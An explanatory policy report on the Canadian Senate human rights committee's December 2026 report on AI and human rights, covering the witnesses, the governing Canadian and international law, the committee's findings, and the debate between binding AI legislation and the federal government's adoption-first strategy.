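# The Canadian Senate committee report "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights" (December 2026)

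## The committee, its study and the rights it relies on

Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: Navigating the risks and opportunities of AI* in December 2026. It is the committee's sixth report of the current session, judging by the Senate's file name. The committee argues that AI is changing workplaces, education and public services across Canada, and that its harms may outweigh its benefits unless governments approach it in terms of human rights. The committee wants the benefits shared fairly through a "human rights-based approach", which judges AI policy by whether it respects people's legal rights and protects economic security, accountability and equal opportunity.

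### What a Senate committee report can do

The Governor General fills the Senate's 105 seats on the prime minister's advice. Senators may serve until they turn 75, so committee members don't face voters over their recommendations. A standing committee is a small, permanent group of senators that questions witnesses, mostly in public, and writes reports on its assigned subject. To begin a study, it normally needs an order of reference, which is a motion of the whole Senate that sets the subject and deadline. Senator Paulette Senior, who chairs the committee, moved the order for the AI study on February 5, 2026, and the Senate agreed to it without debate.

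The report is not binding, so the government can ignore its recommendations, and until the Senate votes to adopt it, it expresses only the committee's view. Usually the chair tables the report, which means formally placing it before the Senate. A senator then moves to put it on the agenda of a later sitting, where the Senate can debate it, adopt it or take no action. When the Senate is not sitting, a committee with permission can instead deposit its report with the Clerk, the Senate's chief administrator, and the deposit counts as tabling. The order for the AI study included that permission. The committee had already used this route for its second report, on antisemitism, which it deposited on April 21, 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026).

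Under its rules, the Senate can request a government response to a committee report it has adopted, if the report or the motion to adopt it contains the request. The government's leader in the Senate then has 150 calendar days to table a response or explain why there is none. It is unclear whether the committee has asked for a response to the AI report. If the Senate adopted the report with such a request before the end of December 2026, the response would be due in May 2027. The UK government had only two months to reply to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published on September 14.

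### The study and its witnesses

In its order of reference, the Senate asked the committee to study how AI affects human rights and economic security, "especially in relation to vulnerable groups and the international human right to work" (Senate of Canada, *Committee Authorized to Study the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, 2026). Economic security here means a person's reasonable assurance of a stable income and livelihood. The order joins two subjects that Canadian law keeps well apart, since equality law, with its tribunals and remedies, covers how institutions treat vulnerable groups, while the availability of work is mostly a matter of economic policy.

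The committee had until December 31, 2026 to report, and 180 days after tabling the report to publicise its findings. The Senate had also given its Social Affairs committee a separate AI study with the same deadline, and in the spring all senators met as a Committee of the Whole to discuss AI.

The committee held hearings on five Mondays between February 23 and May 4, and 28 witnesses appeared over about eleven hours of public session. The Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) for the first day list a wide range of witnesses. The committee first heard from two officials from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, and from Emmanuel Zangio, a policy analyst and fellow of the 1834 Fellowship, a program for young Black Canadians. An hour later it heard from the computer scientist David Krueger and from ControlAI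 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations that warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The economist Joel Blit and the political scientist Wendy Wong appeared last.

After a gap of seven weeks, the committee turned to firms and jobs. According to its minutes, the witnesses on April 13 were the head of Arteria AI, a Canadian software company; researchers from two think tanks, the Dais and the C.D. Howe Institute; the Canadian Union of Public Employees; and the Prince Edward Island Federation of Agriculture. Six academics appeared on April 20, including Teresa Scassa, who works on information law, and Evelyn Forget, an economist known for research on basic income. The witnesses on April 27 were Farm Credit Canada, a lender; an investigator from Amnesty International's technology arm; the head of the hiring-software company Knockri; and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's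 cyber ambassador. The last witnesses, on May 4, were Mentor Canada, which promotes mentoring for young people, and three law professors.

Twelve of the 28 witnesses were academics, five of whom work on law. One trade union appeared. Nobody came from a provincial government, although the provinces govern most workplaces and nearly all schools. Nobody came from the Canadian Human Rights Commission either, the federal body that receives discrimination complaints. Written submissions may have filled some of the gap. Still, testimony of this kind is better for showing that a harm can occur, and how, than for showing how often it does.

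### The right to work in international law

The "international human right to work" in the order of reference is the right in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that Canada joined in 1976. States that join recognise everyone's right to the opportunity to "gain his living by work which he freely chooses or accepts" and promise to take appropriate steps to safeguard it. Under the article, these steps include vocational guidance and training, and policies aimed at steady development and full and productive employment.

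The article protects the opportunity to work but does not promise anyone a job, including the one they already have. The UN committee of experts that monitors the treaty made this explicit in 2005, when it wrote in its General Comment No. 18 that the right to work is not an absolute right to obtain employment. The experts also stressed access to work. A labour market with plenty of vacancies still fails the standard if employers exclude people because of race, sex or disability.

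Article 2 of the same treaty sets out how much a state must do and how fast. Each state undertakes to use "the maximum of its available resources" to realise the rights progressively, a duty lawyers call progressive realization. A country is in breach if it does nothing, or if it could plainly do more and cannot explain why it has not. High unemployment alone is not a breach. Some duties apply immediately, whatever the budget: the government must start taking deliberate and targeted steps, and it must not discriminate. A government also needs strong justification for going backwards, for example by scrapping a retraining program without replacing it. People who accept all of this still disagree about whether it obliges Canada to act before people lose jobs to AI.

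The treaty has limited force in Canadian courts. A treaty becomes domestic law only when Parliament or a provincial legislature passes a statute to implement it, and no statute gives workers a right to sue under Article 6. Judges do consider treaties when they interpret statutes and the constitution. Outside the courts, the UN experts supervise compliance by reviewing Canada's reports every few years. They can criticise what they find but cannot order Canada to act.

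### The Charter and the human rights statutes

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, is much stronger law because courts can strike down statutes that violate it. But it applies more narrowly. It binds only legislatures, governments, and bodies that governments control or that carry out government functions. A person can invoke it against a federal department that uses software to sort visa files, but not against a private company that uses software to sort job applications.

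The Charter rights most important to the study's topics are equality without discrimination (section 15) and freedom from unreasonable search or seizure (section 8), which courts have developed into a protection of privacy. Section 1 allows a government to restrict either right if it can show that the restriction is reasonable and justified in a free and democratic society.

The Charter contains no general right to work. Section 6 gives citizens and permanent residents a right to pursue a livelihood in any province. In 1984, a lawyer named Joel Skapinker asked the Supreme Court of Canada to read this as a separate right to work. The Court rejected that reading and held that the section protects movement between provinces.

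People rely on human rights statutes in claims against private employers. The Canadian Human Rights Act of 1977 prohibits discrimination in employment and services on thirteen grounds, including race, sex, age and disability. It covers federal departments and private employers in federally regulated industries: banks, airlines, railways, telephone companies and interprovincial trucking companies. Every province and territory has its own statute for most other workplaces, such as shops, factories and law offices. Under all of these laws, a complainant does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. A harmful effect connected to a protected ground is enough, unless the employer can justify the practice. This is especially important when a computer produces a decision and no manager intended the result.

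### The bank teller and the shop worker

Suppose a bank and a clothing chain in the same Toronto mall buy the same automated decision system, which is software that makes decisions about people or helps someone make them. The system ranks job applicants and marks down gaps in their work history, so it turns away more women who have taken time out to raise children.

A woman who applied to be a bank teller can complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which can send her case to a federal tribunal. A woman who applied to the clothing shop goes to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario. Neither can use the Charter against the employer. So far their positions are alike, because they would make much the same legal argument, though to different bodies.

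Parliament could require banks to test hiring software for bias before using it, but it could not impose that duty on clothing chains as employers, because only Ontario's legislature can do that for shops in Ontario. The Constitution Act, 1867 gives Parliament power over banking and gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights". Since a 1925 ruling, courts have understood the provincial power to cover labour relations in general. Federally regulated private companies employ only about 6% of Canadian employees, and the federal public service adds a couple of percentage points. Even an ambitious reform of federal employment law would therefore leave more than nine in ten employees unaffected.

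Joining a treaty does not give Parliament power over provincial matters. In 1935 Parliament passed statutes on minimum wages, working hours and weekly rest to carry out international labour conventions that Canada had ratified. Two years later the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck them down. It held that the federal government could enter into treaties on provincial matters, but only the provinces could pass the laws to carry them out. The same reasoning applies to the right to work. Canada as a whole owes the duty under Article 6, but the provinces hold much of the power to fulfil it.

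Ottawa has other tools. It runs employment insurance under a 1940 constitutional amendment, and it can offer the provinces money for training with conditions attached. It could also use its powers over trade and commerce or criminal law to regulate the companies that build and sell AI systems. Such a law might help the shop worker indirectly, by changing the software before the clothing chain buys it. The courts would have to decide how far those powers extend. Education and most health and counselling services are also provincial, so the same limit applies to anything the committee recommends about schools and care.

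### Rights and ethics principles

The usual alternative to a human rights-based approach is a set of ethics principles that organisations adopt voluntarily. A well-known Canadian example is the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the Université de Montréal launched in 2018. It sets out ten principles, including well-being, privacy and equity, and any organisation can sign it. If a signatory buys biased hiring software, it falls short of its own commitment. An applicant it rejected can complain to the press but has no claim against the company under the declaration.

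Rights law starts from the applicant, who holds a right that the employer has a duty to respect. If the employer breaches that duty, a tribunal can order a remedy. In policy, this approach means identifying whose rights an AI system could affect, who must prevent the harm, and where an injured person can seek a remedy, all before the system is used. *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, outlines a 2026 report in which the UN human rights office applies this approach to AI. States must respect rights in their own use of AI, protect people from abuse by others, and take active measures to fulfil rights. These duties apply from a system's design through its sale and purchase to its daily operation.

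Deciding who holds the duty is difficult because the company that builds a system is often not the one that uses it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), applied the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to governments and firms that buy AI without developing it. On that view, the clothing chain cannot leave all the responsibility with its supplier. The British Joint Committee on Human Rights was more worried about suppliers. It found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to customers who are less able to spot a risk or prevent harm, and it wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to do so. The two positions are compatible, but a legislature would have to decide how to divide the duty between developers and buyers.

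Companies can adopt voluntary principles in weeks, whereas a statute takes years, and the principles can address concerns that no existing right covers. They also differ less sharply from a human rights-based approach than advocates of either sometimes suggest. The Guiding Principles do not bind companies, so a government could endorse a human rights-based approach without creating any new legal duty. A right's practical effect depends on whether national law makes someone responsible for upholding it and provides a remedy when they fail.

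The rights in the committee's order of reference differ greatly on that test. The woman the software rejected can go to a tribunal and win compensation if she proves discrimination. A teller who loses her job to a machine, with no discrimination involved, can claim notice, severance pay and employment insurance if she qualifies, but no Canadian tribunal will hear a claim that Canada has failed to safeguard her right to work.

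## What the committee found and what it asks for

The committee's central claim is that AI's harms may outweigh its benefits if people develop and use the technology without a "human rights lens". That claim and the findings below come from the opening of the report's executive summary, published by the Senate of Canada, and do not cover the detailed recommendations, any dissent or the senators' own statements.

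The committee frames its warning as a comparison of harms and benefits, but rights law does not usually work that way. A bank whose hiring software turns away women cannot defend itself by showing that it saved more money than the rejected applicants lost. It has to justify the practice itself. A human rights approach would therefore rule out some ways of getting the benefits of AI, even when the total benefit exceeded the total harm.

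### Benefits and jobs

The committee sees AI's benefits as higher productivity, faster scientific discovery, wider access to knowledge and innovation across the economy. It mostly describes them as potential, although the Senate's online introduction to the report notes that some sectors have "already demonstrably benefited". The introduction to the French version, Sénat du Canada's *L’intelligence artificielle et les droits de la personne*, warns that at this early stage nothing guarantees that society as a whole will benefit.

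The committee found the evidence on AI's net effect on employment inconclusive. This doesn't mean that AI has had no effect, or that the jobs lost and gained cancel out. The committee is much firmer that AI "is already reshaping workplaces, education, and public services", for better and for worse.

The report also says that AI "has the potential to augment and displace workers". The same software can do both. If it lets each of ten translators handle twice as many documents, it augments all ten, but their employer will need only five of them unless demand for translation grows.

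The committee warns that AI "may reduce entry-level employment opportunities" for young people. That could happen with no change in total employment. An accounting firm might, for example, stop hiring five graduates a year because software now does their work, and instead hire five experienced accountants to check its output. The firm's headcount would stay the same, but five graduates would lose a way into the profession. Article 6 of the UN treaty protects the opportunity to work, so such a loss could matter under the treaty even if total employment did not fall.

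### Inequality and anti-Black racism

The committee says that AI "may deepen existing inequalities" in marginalized communities, and it mentions anti-Black violence and misogynoir. The American scholar Moya Bailey coined "misogynoir" for hatred of Black women, who face racism and sexism together.

This finding concerns existing inequalities, and the committee again states it as a possibility. Testing it would require comparing the software with whatever it replaces, because human managers discriminate too, and a biased system could still discriminate less than a manager does.

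Checks for bias in software can also miss misogynoir. A hiring system might shortlist 40% of Black men, white women and white men, but only 20% of Black women. If the four groups are the same size, a check by sex would show 30% of women and 40% of men getting through. A check by race would show the same gap between Black and white applicants. Neither check would reveal that Black women account for the whole difference. The Canadian Human Rights Act already covers discrimination on a combination of grounds, so a Black woman complaining about such a system would not have to choose between race and sex. She would still need someone to have compared shortlisting rates by race and sex together.

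One plausible way AI could lead to violence is through online abuse, because people can easily use it to produce threats in bulk or fake sexual images of a real woman.

### Surveillance, discrimination and accountability

The committee is less tentative about practices in workplaces and services. It takes "the growing use of workplace surveillance technologies" and "the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms" as given. It also names algorithmic discrimination and the replacement of trusted professionals.

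Workplace surveillance here means collecting and analysing electronic data on workers' activity, location, speech or behaviour. Algorithmic discrimination means that an automated system treats someone worse in connection with a protected characteristic, whether or not anyone intended it. Surveillance can lead to discrimination. For example, call centre software that scores staff on the length of their pauses may mark down a worker whose disability means she needs more breaks, and her manager may see only the score.

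The finding about accountability is the boldest, and taken literally it would be wrong, because human rights tribunals already hear discrimination complaints. Its accuracy therefore depends largely on the word "meaningful". A right to complain is of little use to an applicant who never learns that software ranked her, or cannot find out how.

The senators also have their own reasons to doubt the existing process, which would send the bank teller's complaint about hiring software to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. In 2023 the Treasury Board Secretariat, which acts as the federal government's employer, found that the commission had discriminated against its own Black and racialized employees. The committee investigated and published a report on the commission that December.

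The concern about trusted professionals overlaps with the one about displaced workers, but it also covers the people those professionals serve. If a school replaces a counsellor with a chatbot, generous severance pay would help the counsellor, but the pupils would still lose an adult they could confide in.

### What the committee wants governments to do

Overall, the committee asks for a human rights-based approach. The Senate's French text uses a different verb for each aim: the approach should protect economic security, promote accountability and guarantee equality of opportunity. This may only be a translator's choice, but a guarantee of equal opportunity fits the UN treaty quite well, since the duty not to discriminate applies immediately.

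How much such an approach would change depends on whether governments use internal policy, legislation or spending. Ministers can change internal policy on how federal departments use AI without a new law. New duties on private employers would generally need legislation, most of it provincial. Economic security depends largely on funding, for instance to retrain people or subsidise first jobs. These are options open to governments, not the committee's recommendations.

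The same caution applies to witnesses' requests. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) urged the senators to support strong laws protecting workers' jobs and human rights. It complained that employers and governments often bring in new technology without consulting workers. It also said that jobs dominated by women are twice as likely to be affected by AI, partly because so many women do clerical work. That would be relevant to the finding on inequality, although a job can be "affected" without disappearing.

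On consultation, the federal Canada Labour Code already generally requires a unionised employer to give the union 120 days' notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the terms or security of employment of a significant number of employees. But the code does not cover most of CUPE's members, who work in places such as hospitals, schools and city governments.

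## The case for a binding AI law built on human rights

Canadian human rights tribunals act only after someone complains, and often take years to decide. Supporters of a general AI law want companies and governments to meet certain duties before they use a system, and a regulator to check that they do. On April 20, Senator David Arnot asked whether relying on the courts meant "accepting that protection will come only after harm has occurred" (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, 2026). The legal scholar Martin Kwan answered that the treaty right to work already obliges Canada to act early, through training and career guidance. That is a fair reading, but nobody can enforce the duty in a Canadian court, and career guidance does not correct a biased hiring system.

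### A charter of rights for the AI age

David Lie, a computer engineer who directs a technology institute at the University of Toronto, argued for new legislation at the same hearing. He started with a 2021 attack by criminals on Newfoundland and Labrador's health authority. They used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Hospitals cancelled surgeries and chemotherapy, the attackers compromised the personal information of over 100,000 people, and the province lost at least $16 million.

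Lie then discussed the AI company Anthropic's announcement, earlier that April, that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software and that only a few organisations would get access to it. Lie thought restricting access was responsible in some ways, but it also left everyone else unable to judge what the model could do, so a provincial health authority could not tell whether attacks like the one in 2021 were about to become more common.

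A company in Anthropic's position has good safety reasons to keep such knowledge private, and may have commercial reasons too. Outsiders cannot tell which matter more to the company. Lie wanted regulators, independent experts and the public to have enough information to assess the risks, but publishing every software flaw would help attackers. To avoid this, a statute could give a regulator full access in confidence and the public a summary. British regulators also lack such access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to examine models among the gaps in UK law.

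Lie told the senators that Canada "still lacks any comprehensive AI legislation". He proposed a "charter of rights for the AI age" with three priorities: protecting children, ensuring transparency, and having humans make all major decisions and take responsibility for them, especially decisions involving moral judgment. He also wanted Parliament to revive parts of Bill C-27, the failed federal bill that contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

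The word "charter" could be misread as a call to add rights to the constitutional Charter, which would normally take the agreement of Parliament and of at least seven provinces with half the country's population. Lie also called for an enforceable regulatory framework, which Parliament could enact as an ordinary statute, within the limits of federal power. Unlike the constitutional Charter, such a statute could bind private companies.

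Lie's rule about human decisions partly reflects a technical problem. He said that nobody has methods to explain the outputs of the most capable models, and that the problem is getting worse. He would therefore rather restrict how organisations use such models than require explanations. Katie Szilagyi, a law professor at the University of Manitoba, told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (2026) on May 4 that the right to an explanation in European data protection law is "a little bit hollow" for the same reason.

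But human decision-makers are not a very reliable safeguard either. Szilagyi cited decades of research showing that people who monitor automated systems come to trust them too much. A recruiter with 300 rankings to approve may approve them all without checking them. Lie himself pointed out that human review does not make a hiring decision free of bias, and that software is easier to test than a person. A tester can submit the same application twice with one word changed and compare the results. A duty to run that test might help the woman whose career gap counts against her more than a duty to have a manager sign off.

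### Thomasen on hype, profit and inevitability

Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of Windsor, also testified on May 4. She asked the senators to be "meticulously precise" by describing what each AI application does today and labelling anything hypothetical as such. For example, she said promoters sometimes use the claim that AI may someday cure cancer to suggest that the public should accept risks to health, while researchers are already raising alarms about cancer risks from data centres. By her own standard, the claim about data centres would also need evidence, and she gave no figures for that risk.

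Thomasen's test is a useful check on the committee's warning that AI's harms may outweigh its benefits, since both the harms and the benefits include things that have not happened. It also weakens some arguments for regulation, such as witnesses' warnings in February about superintelligent AI, which does not exist yet. But regulators who considered only what AI could already do would have been unprepared for Claude Mythos. Thomasen did allow for some foresight, since she wanted lawmakers to act early where the risks are real, particularly where there is evidence that harm is already under way.

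She argued most forcefully against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows an inevitable course and that law has little influence on it. She pointed out that Canadians no longer put asbestos in houses or lead in paint, and that governments banned the pesticide DDT. Car makers changed their designs after lawsuits led an American agency to set standards that took pedestrians into account.

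These cases show that governments can change or remove a product already in wide use. In most of them, the law came after decades of harm, which is why Thomasen wants it sooner for AI. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because an inspector can find asbestos in a wall, but anyone in Canada can open a foreign chatbot or download a model. Senator Marilou McPhedran made a similar objection, that passing a law does not ensure it is implemented. Thomasen accepted that law alone would not be enough, but said the industry profits from the idea that nothing can be done.

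Profit was central to Thomasen's argument. Investors have put billions of dollars into large AI systems without yet making a return, so companies race to build bigger ones and sell them quickly. She linked this race to poorly checked training data, alleged mass violations of privacy and copyright, and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries who test systems and moderate their output. She thought law could change which practices are profitable.

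Suppose one maker of hiring software spends $200,000 a year on testing for bias and a rival spends nothing. If employers cannot tell the difference, the rival can charge less and win their business. A legal duty to test would remove that advantage because it would bind both companies, whereas the rival could decline to sign a voluntary code.

When McPhedran asked what mattered most, however, Thomasen chose stronger general laws that apply whatever the technology, rather than an AI statute. She wanted better protection for workers, especially gig workers, and stronger privacy rights. Her testimony therefore supports binding law in general more than it supports a dedicated AI act. Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, agreed about general rights but thought Canada might need broader AI legislation as well. She wanted developers to consider safety and privacy at every stage of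 design, and independent assessors to review systems after release, more often where the use is sensitive.

A privacy statute covers tracking devices and AI systems alike, so no one has to argue about whether a product counts as AI. But better privacy and labour law would not by itself let a regulator examine a model like Claude Mythos before its release. Parliament would have to create that power, in an AI act or elsewhere.

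### Data taken from Indigenous peoples

Developers of large language models gather text from much of the public internet. Thomasen told the senators that they had taken Indigenous knowledge in the process, without the communities' consent. In some cases, she said, technology companies had taken language data that Indigenous communities had collected to build their own models. She also objected to companies putting data centres on Indigenous or disputed land, particularly in the Global South, where the centres bring pollution and few jobs.

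Ordinary privacy law is poorly suited to the complaint about data because it mostly protects information about identifiable individuals. A traditional story may identify nobody and belong to a whole community, and one elder who posts a recording online cannot give permission for everyone else. Dunn observed that Canadian law recognises individual rights more easily than collective ones.

Parliament can build on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. A 2021 Canadian statute obliges the federal government to bring federal laws into line with the declaration. An AI law that required developers to get a community's consent would be one way to do this.

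Thomasen contrasted the industry's methods with those of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It built a language model to help return the Māori language to its speakers, and the community controlled how the data was collected and looked after. In 2018 its volunteers recorded about 300 hours of speech in ten days.

Te Hiku Media's work shows that useful AI does not always depend on taking data without permission. It does not show that anyone could build a general chatbot this way, because such chatbots learn from trillions of words written by millions of people. A strict consent rule would probably favour small, specialised models. Thomasen would welcome that, because she suggested small, expert-reviewed data sets as an alternative to ever-bigger models. A government that wants Canadian companies to compete in general-purpose AI would see it as a serious drawback.

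### Checks before use

The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Artificial intelligence should benefit everyone* appeared on June 8, 2026, four days after the government released its national AI strategy, AI for All. In it, three commissioners welcomed the strategy's commitments to equity and accessibility, but argued that Canada could not rely only on finding harms once systems were in use. The Commission itself handles complaints, so this was a notable admission that complaints have limits.

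The commissioners called for strong oversight and a human rights impact assessment before anyone uses AI in areas that affect access to jobs, housing, health care, education, benefits, policing or justice. For the assessment, an organisation works out whose rights a system could affect, tests for those effects and fixes what it finds. The bank in the Toronto mall would have to compare how its software ranks applicants with and without career gaps before screening real applicants. The commissioners also wanted accessible ways for people to get redress.

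The statement does not ask for a new AI act. A Treasury Board directive already requires federal departments to assess the automated decision systems they use. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that departments assess themselves, that nobody audits or enforces the results, and that individuals cannot enforce the directive. It wants Parliament to turn the directive's principles into statutory rights across all sectors, with mandatory assessments, independent audits, human review and a right to sue. Covering most workplaces would also require provincial laws.

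Not all supporters of binding rules oppose the strategy. The Canadian Labour Congress, the country's main union federation, called for stronger AI laws and independent oversight in its *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government's AI strategy* (2026), but also welcomed the government's "proactive approach".

### The Council of Europe convention

Canada signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in February 2025. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union.

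A country that ratifies the convention must make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from their design to their retirement. It must have a process for identifying and reducing risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. When a system could significantly affect people's rights, they must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions and have somewhere to complain. The country also needs an independent oversight body and must report to the other members on what it has done.

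These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a country must address the risks but may choose how, and it need not legislate. National security activities are exempt, and the convention does not cover national defence. It also provides no court where a Canadian could take a complaint. Ratification would therefore oblige Canada to do more about visa software in a federal department than about hiring software in a bank, and it would not necessarily lead to an AI act.

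Senator Kim Pate remarked on April 20 that signing a convention does not bind a country. This is nearly right, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Canada probably could not deliberately dismantle every remedy for people whom AI harms, but it does not have to create an oversight body, require assessments or pass any law.

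The federal cabinet could ratify the convention on its own authority, although Canadian governments usually first change any laws that conflict with a treaty. Ratification would not widen Parliament's powers, and the convention allows for this by letting a federal state reserve the right to take on only the obligations that fit its division of powers.

### Proposals from two parliaments

The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology reached a firmer conclusion in its 2026 interim report on AI. After six meetings, it recommended that the government "urgently" develop a comprehensive legal framework for AI. It said Bill C-34, the digital safety bill that would put duties on chatbot companies, falls short of such a framework because many of AI's risks are unrelated to chatbots. Paulette Senior, who chairs the human rights committee, also sits on the social affairs committee,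 so the two committees' conclusions are not entirely independent.

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan. The inquiry lasted over a year and included ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee objected that UK laws mostly apply when a system is used, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block the release of dangerous ones. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

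| | Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | An independent authority to implement and enforce the law | One statutory body that monitors harms, takes concerns about AI and can impose sanctions |
| Before release | Testing that depends on the level of risk | Approval in advance for high-risk systems |
| Who has duties | Not specified | Everyone in the supply chain, according to their role and the gravity of the risk |
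| Bans | None proposed | Some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques and some profiling, after public consultation |
| Redress | Not specified | Notice that AI is in use, and better ways to challenge decisions |

The British plan covers more of the questions a drafter would face. It would require developers as well as employers to take steps to prevent harm, which addresses the case of an employer who bought biased software in good faith. It also addresses the case of the overworked recruiter, because the committee said that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement. The Canadian senators were more specific about existing statutes, and wanted the new framework to modernise federal privacy and access-to-information law. That would partly satisfy Thomasen's preference for general rights.

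They also wanted the law to follow the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. This is hard to reconcile with Thomasen's demand for evidence over speculation. A regulator applying the principle might hold back a medical system over a harm nobody has observed, and the delay would harm patients.

The social affairs committee also made an economic argument for regulation. It cited a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI, and it considered low trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. If a strong law made people more confident, businesses and customers might use AI more. The survey shows that trust is low, but not that legislation would increase it. People may distrust AI because it makes mistakes or because they fear for their jobs.

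The British government has not yet taken up the plan. Its response was due by November 14, and campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that none had appeared. Privacy International, which signed the letter, had advised the committee to treat AI like any other technology and expect it to comply with human rights law. It evidently considers that advice compatible with asking for an AI bill.

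### Grading duties by risk

A common objection to general AI laws is that "AI" covers too much, so a rule broad enough for both spam filters and parole decisions will be vague, and a precise one will soon be out of date. Szilagyi described the timing problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers don't know early on what a technology will do, and by the time they know, too many people depend on it to regulate it easily.

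The usual reply is to set duties according to risk, as the European Union does in its AI Act of 2024. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* contrasts AIDA, which covered only "high-impact" systems, with the EU's four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The EU bans unacceptable-risk uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything but medical or safety reasons. It places no special duties on minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

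Under the EU's AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Its developer must check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system and assign someone competent to oversee it. These duties are fairly specific. The European Commission can keep the law current by adding uses in certain fields to the high-risk list without new legislation.

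Much of this has not yet taken effect. As PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* recounts, the bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, but on June 29 of that year EU governments gave final approval to a delay, which Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes as part of a package to simplify the rules. These duties will now apply to hiring software from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready.

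The EU has shown that a legislature can write graded duties, but not yet that these duties reduce discrimination or that companies can afford them. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in September that no country's approach to AI was fit for purpose, and he made no exception for the EU. Graded duties also leave hard cases near the boundaries between grades. The Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose partly by whether its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. That threshold is precise and officials can revise it, but it measures only how much computation the training took, and a model trained with less may be just as capable a few years later.

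Lie praised the EU for requiring more oversight where a system could do more harm. Kwan warned that copying the EU's rules might provoke American trade retaliation. Canadians could get some of the benefit of those rules anyway, because a company that sells hiring software in both markets will have to test it for Europe and may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. But if the company sells an untested version in Toronto, an applicant rejected there will have no rights under the European law.

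## The federal government's case for adoption first and narrower rules

The federal government once planned to put graded duties into Canadian law too. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten federal privacy law, but Parliament never passed the bill. Ministers have since preferred to promote the use of AI and write separate rules for particular harms.

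### The failure of AIDA

AIDA would have covered private companies that built or ran AI systems in interprovincial or international trade. A company would have had to decide whether its system was "high-impact" and, if so, assess the risks, including the risk of discriminatory results, and take steps to reduce them. WeirFoulds, a Canadian law firm, also lists public reporting, ministerial orders and new criminal offences, and Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* lists record-keeping and published descriptions of each system.

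Such a law would probably have required the company that sold hiring software to the bank and the clothing chain in Toronto to find out that the software marked applicants down for career gaps. It would not have given the rejected applicants a right to complain.

The drafters left cabinet to define "high-impact" later, by regulation. This annoyed both civil society groups, which feared that cabinet would leave out dangerous systems, and companies, which could not tell whether the law would apply to them. The government proposed a list of categories, including employment decisions, more than a year after introducing the bill.

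Civil society groups also objected that the government had drafted AIDA without consulting the public, had exempted its own departments, and had given enforcement to the minister responsible for promoting the industry. Businesses complained about broad duties, criminal penalties and the risk of regulating well ahead of the United States. An amendment that satisfied one side was likely to increase the other's opposition.

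Bill C-27 was still in a House of Commons committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, ending the session and killing the bill. After the April election, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*. Solomon soon said he would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits.

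### Why adoption comes first

The government's argument starts with productivity, the value an economy produces per hour of work. Canadian workers produced 88% as much per hour as Americans in 1984 and 71% as much in 2022, according to figures the Bank of Canada's Carolyn Rogers presented in 2024. Over the long run, productivity largely determines what employers can pay and what governments can raise in taxes for hospitals, schools and income support.

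*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), better known as AI for All, cites forecasts that AI will add between 0.3% and 1.1% a year to labour productivity. If the gain continued for ten years, output per hour would be about 3% higher at the bottom of the range and nearly 12% higher at the top.

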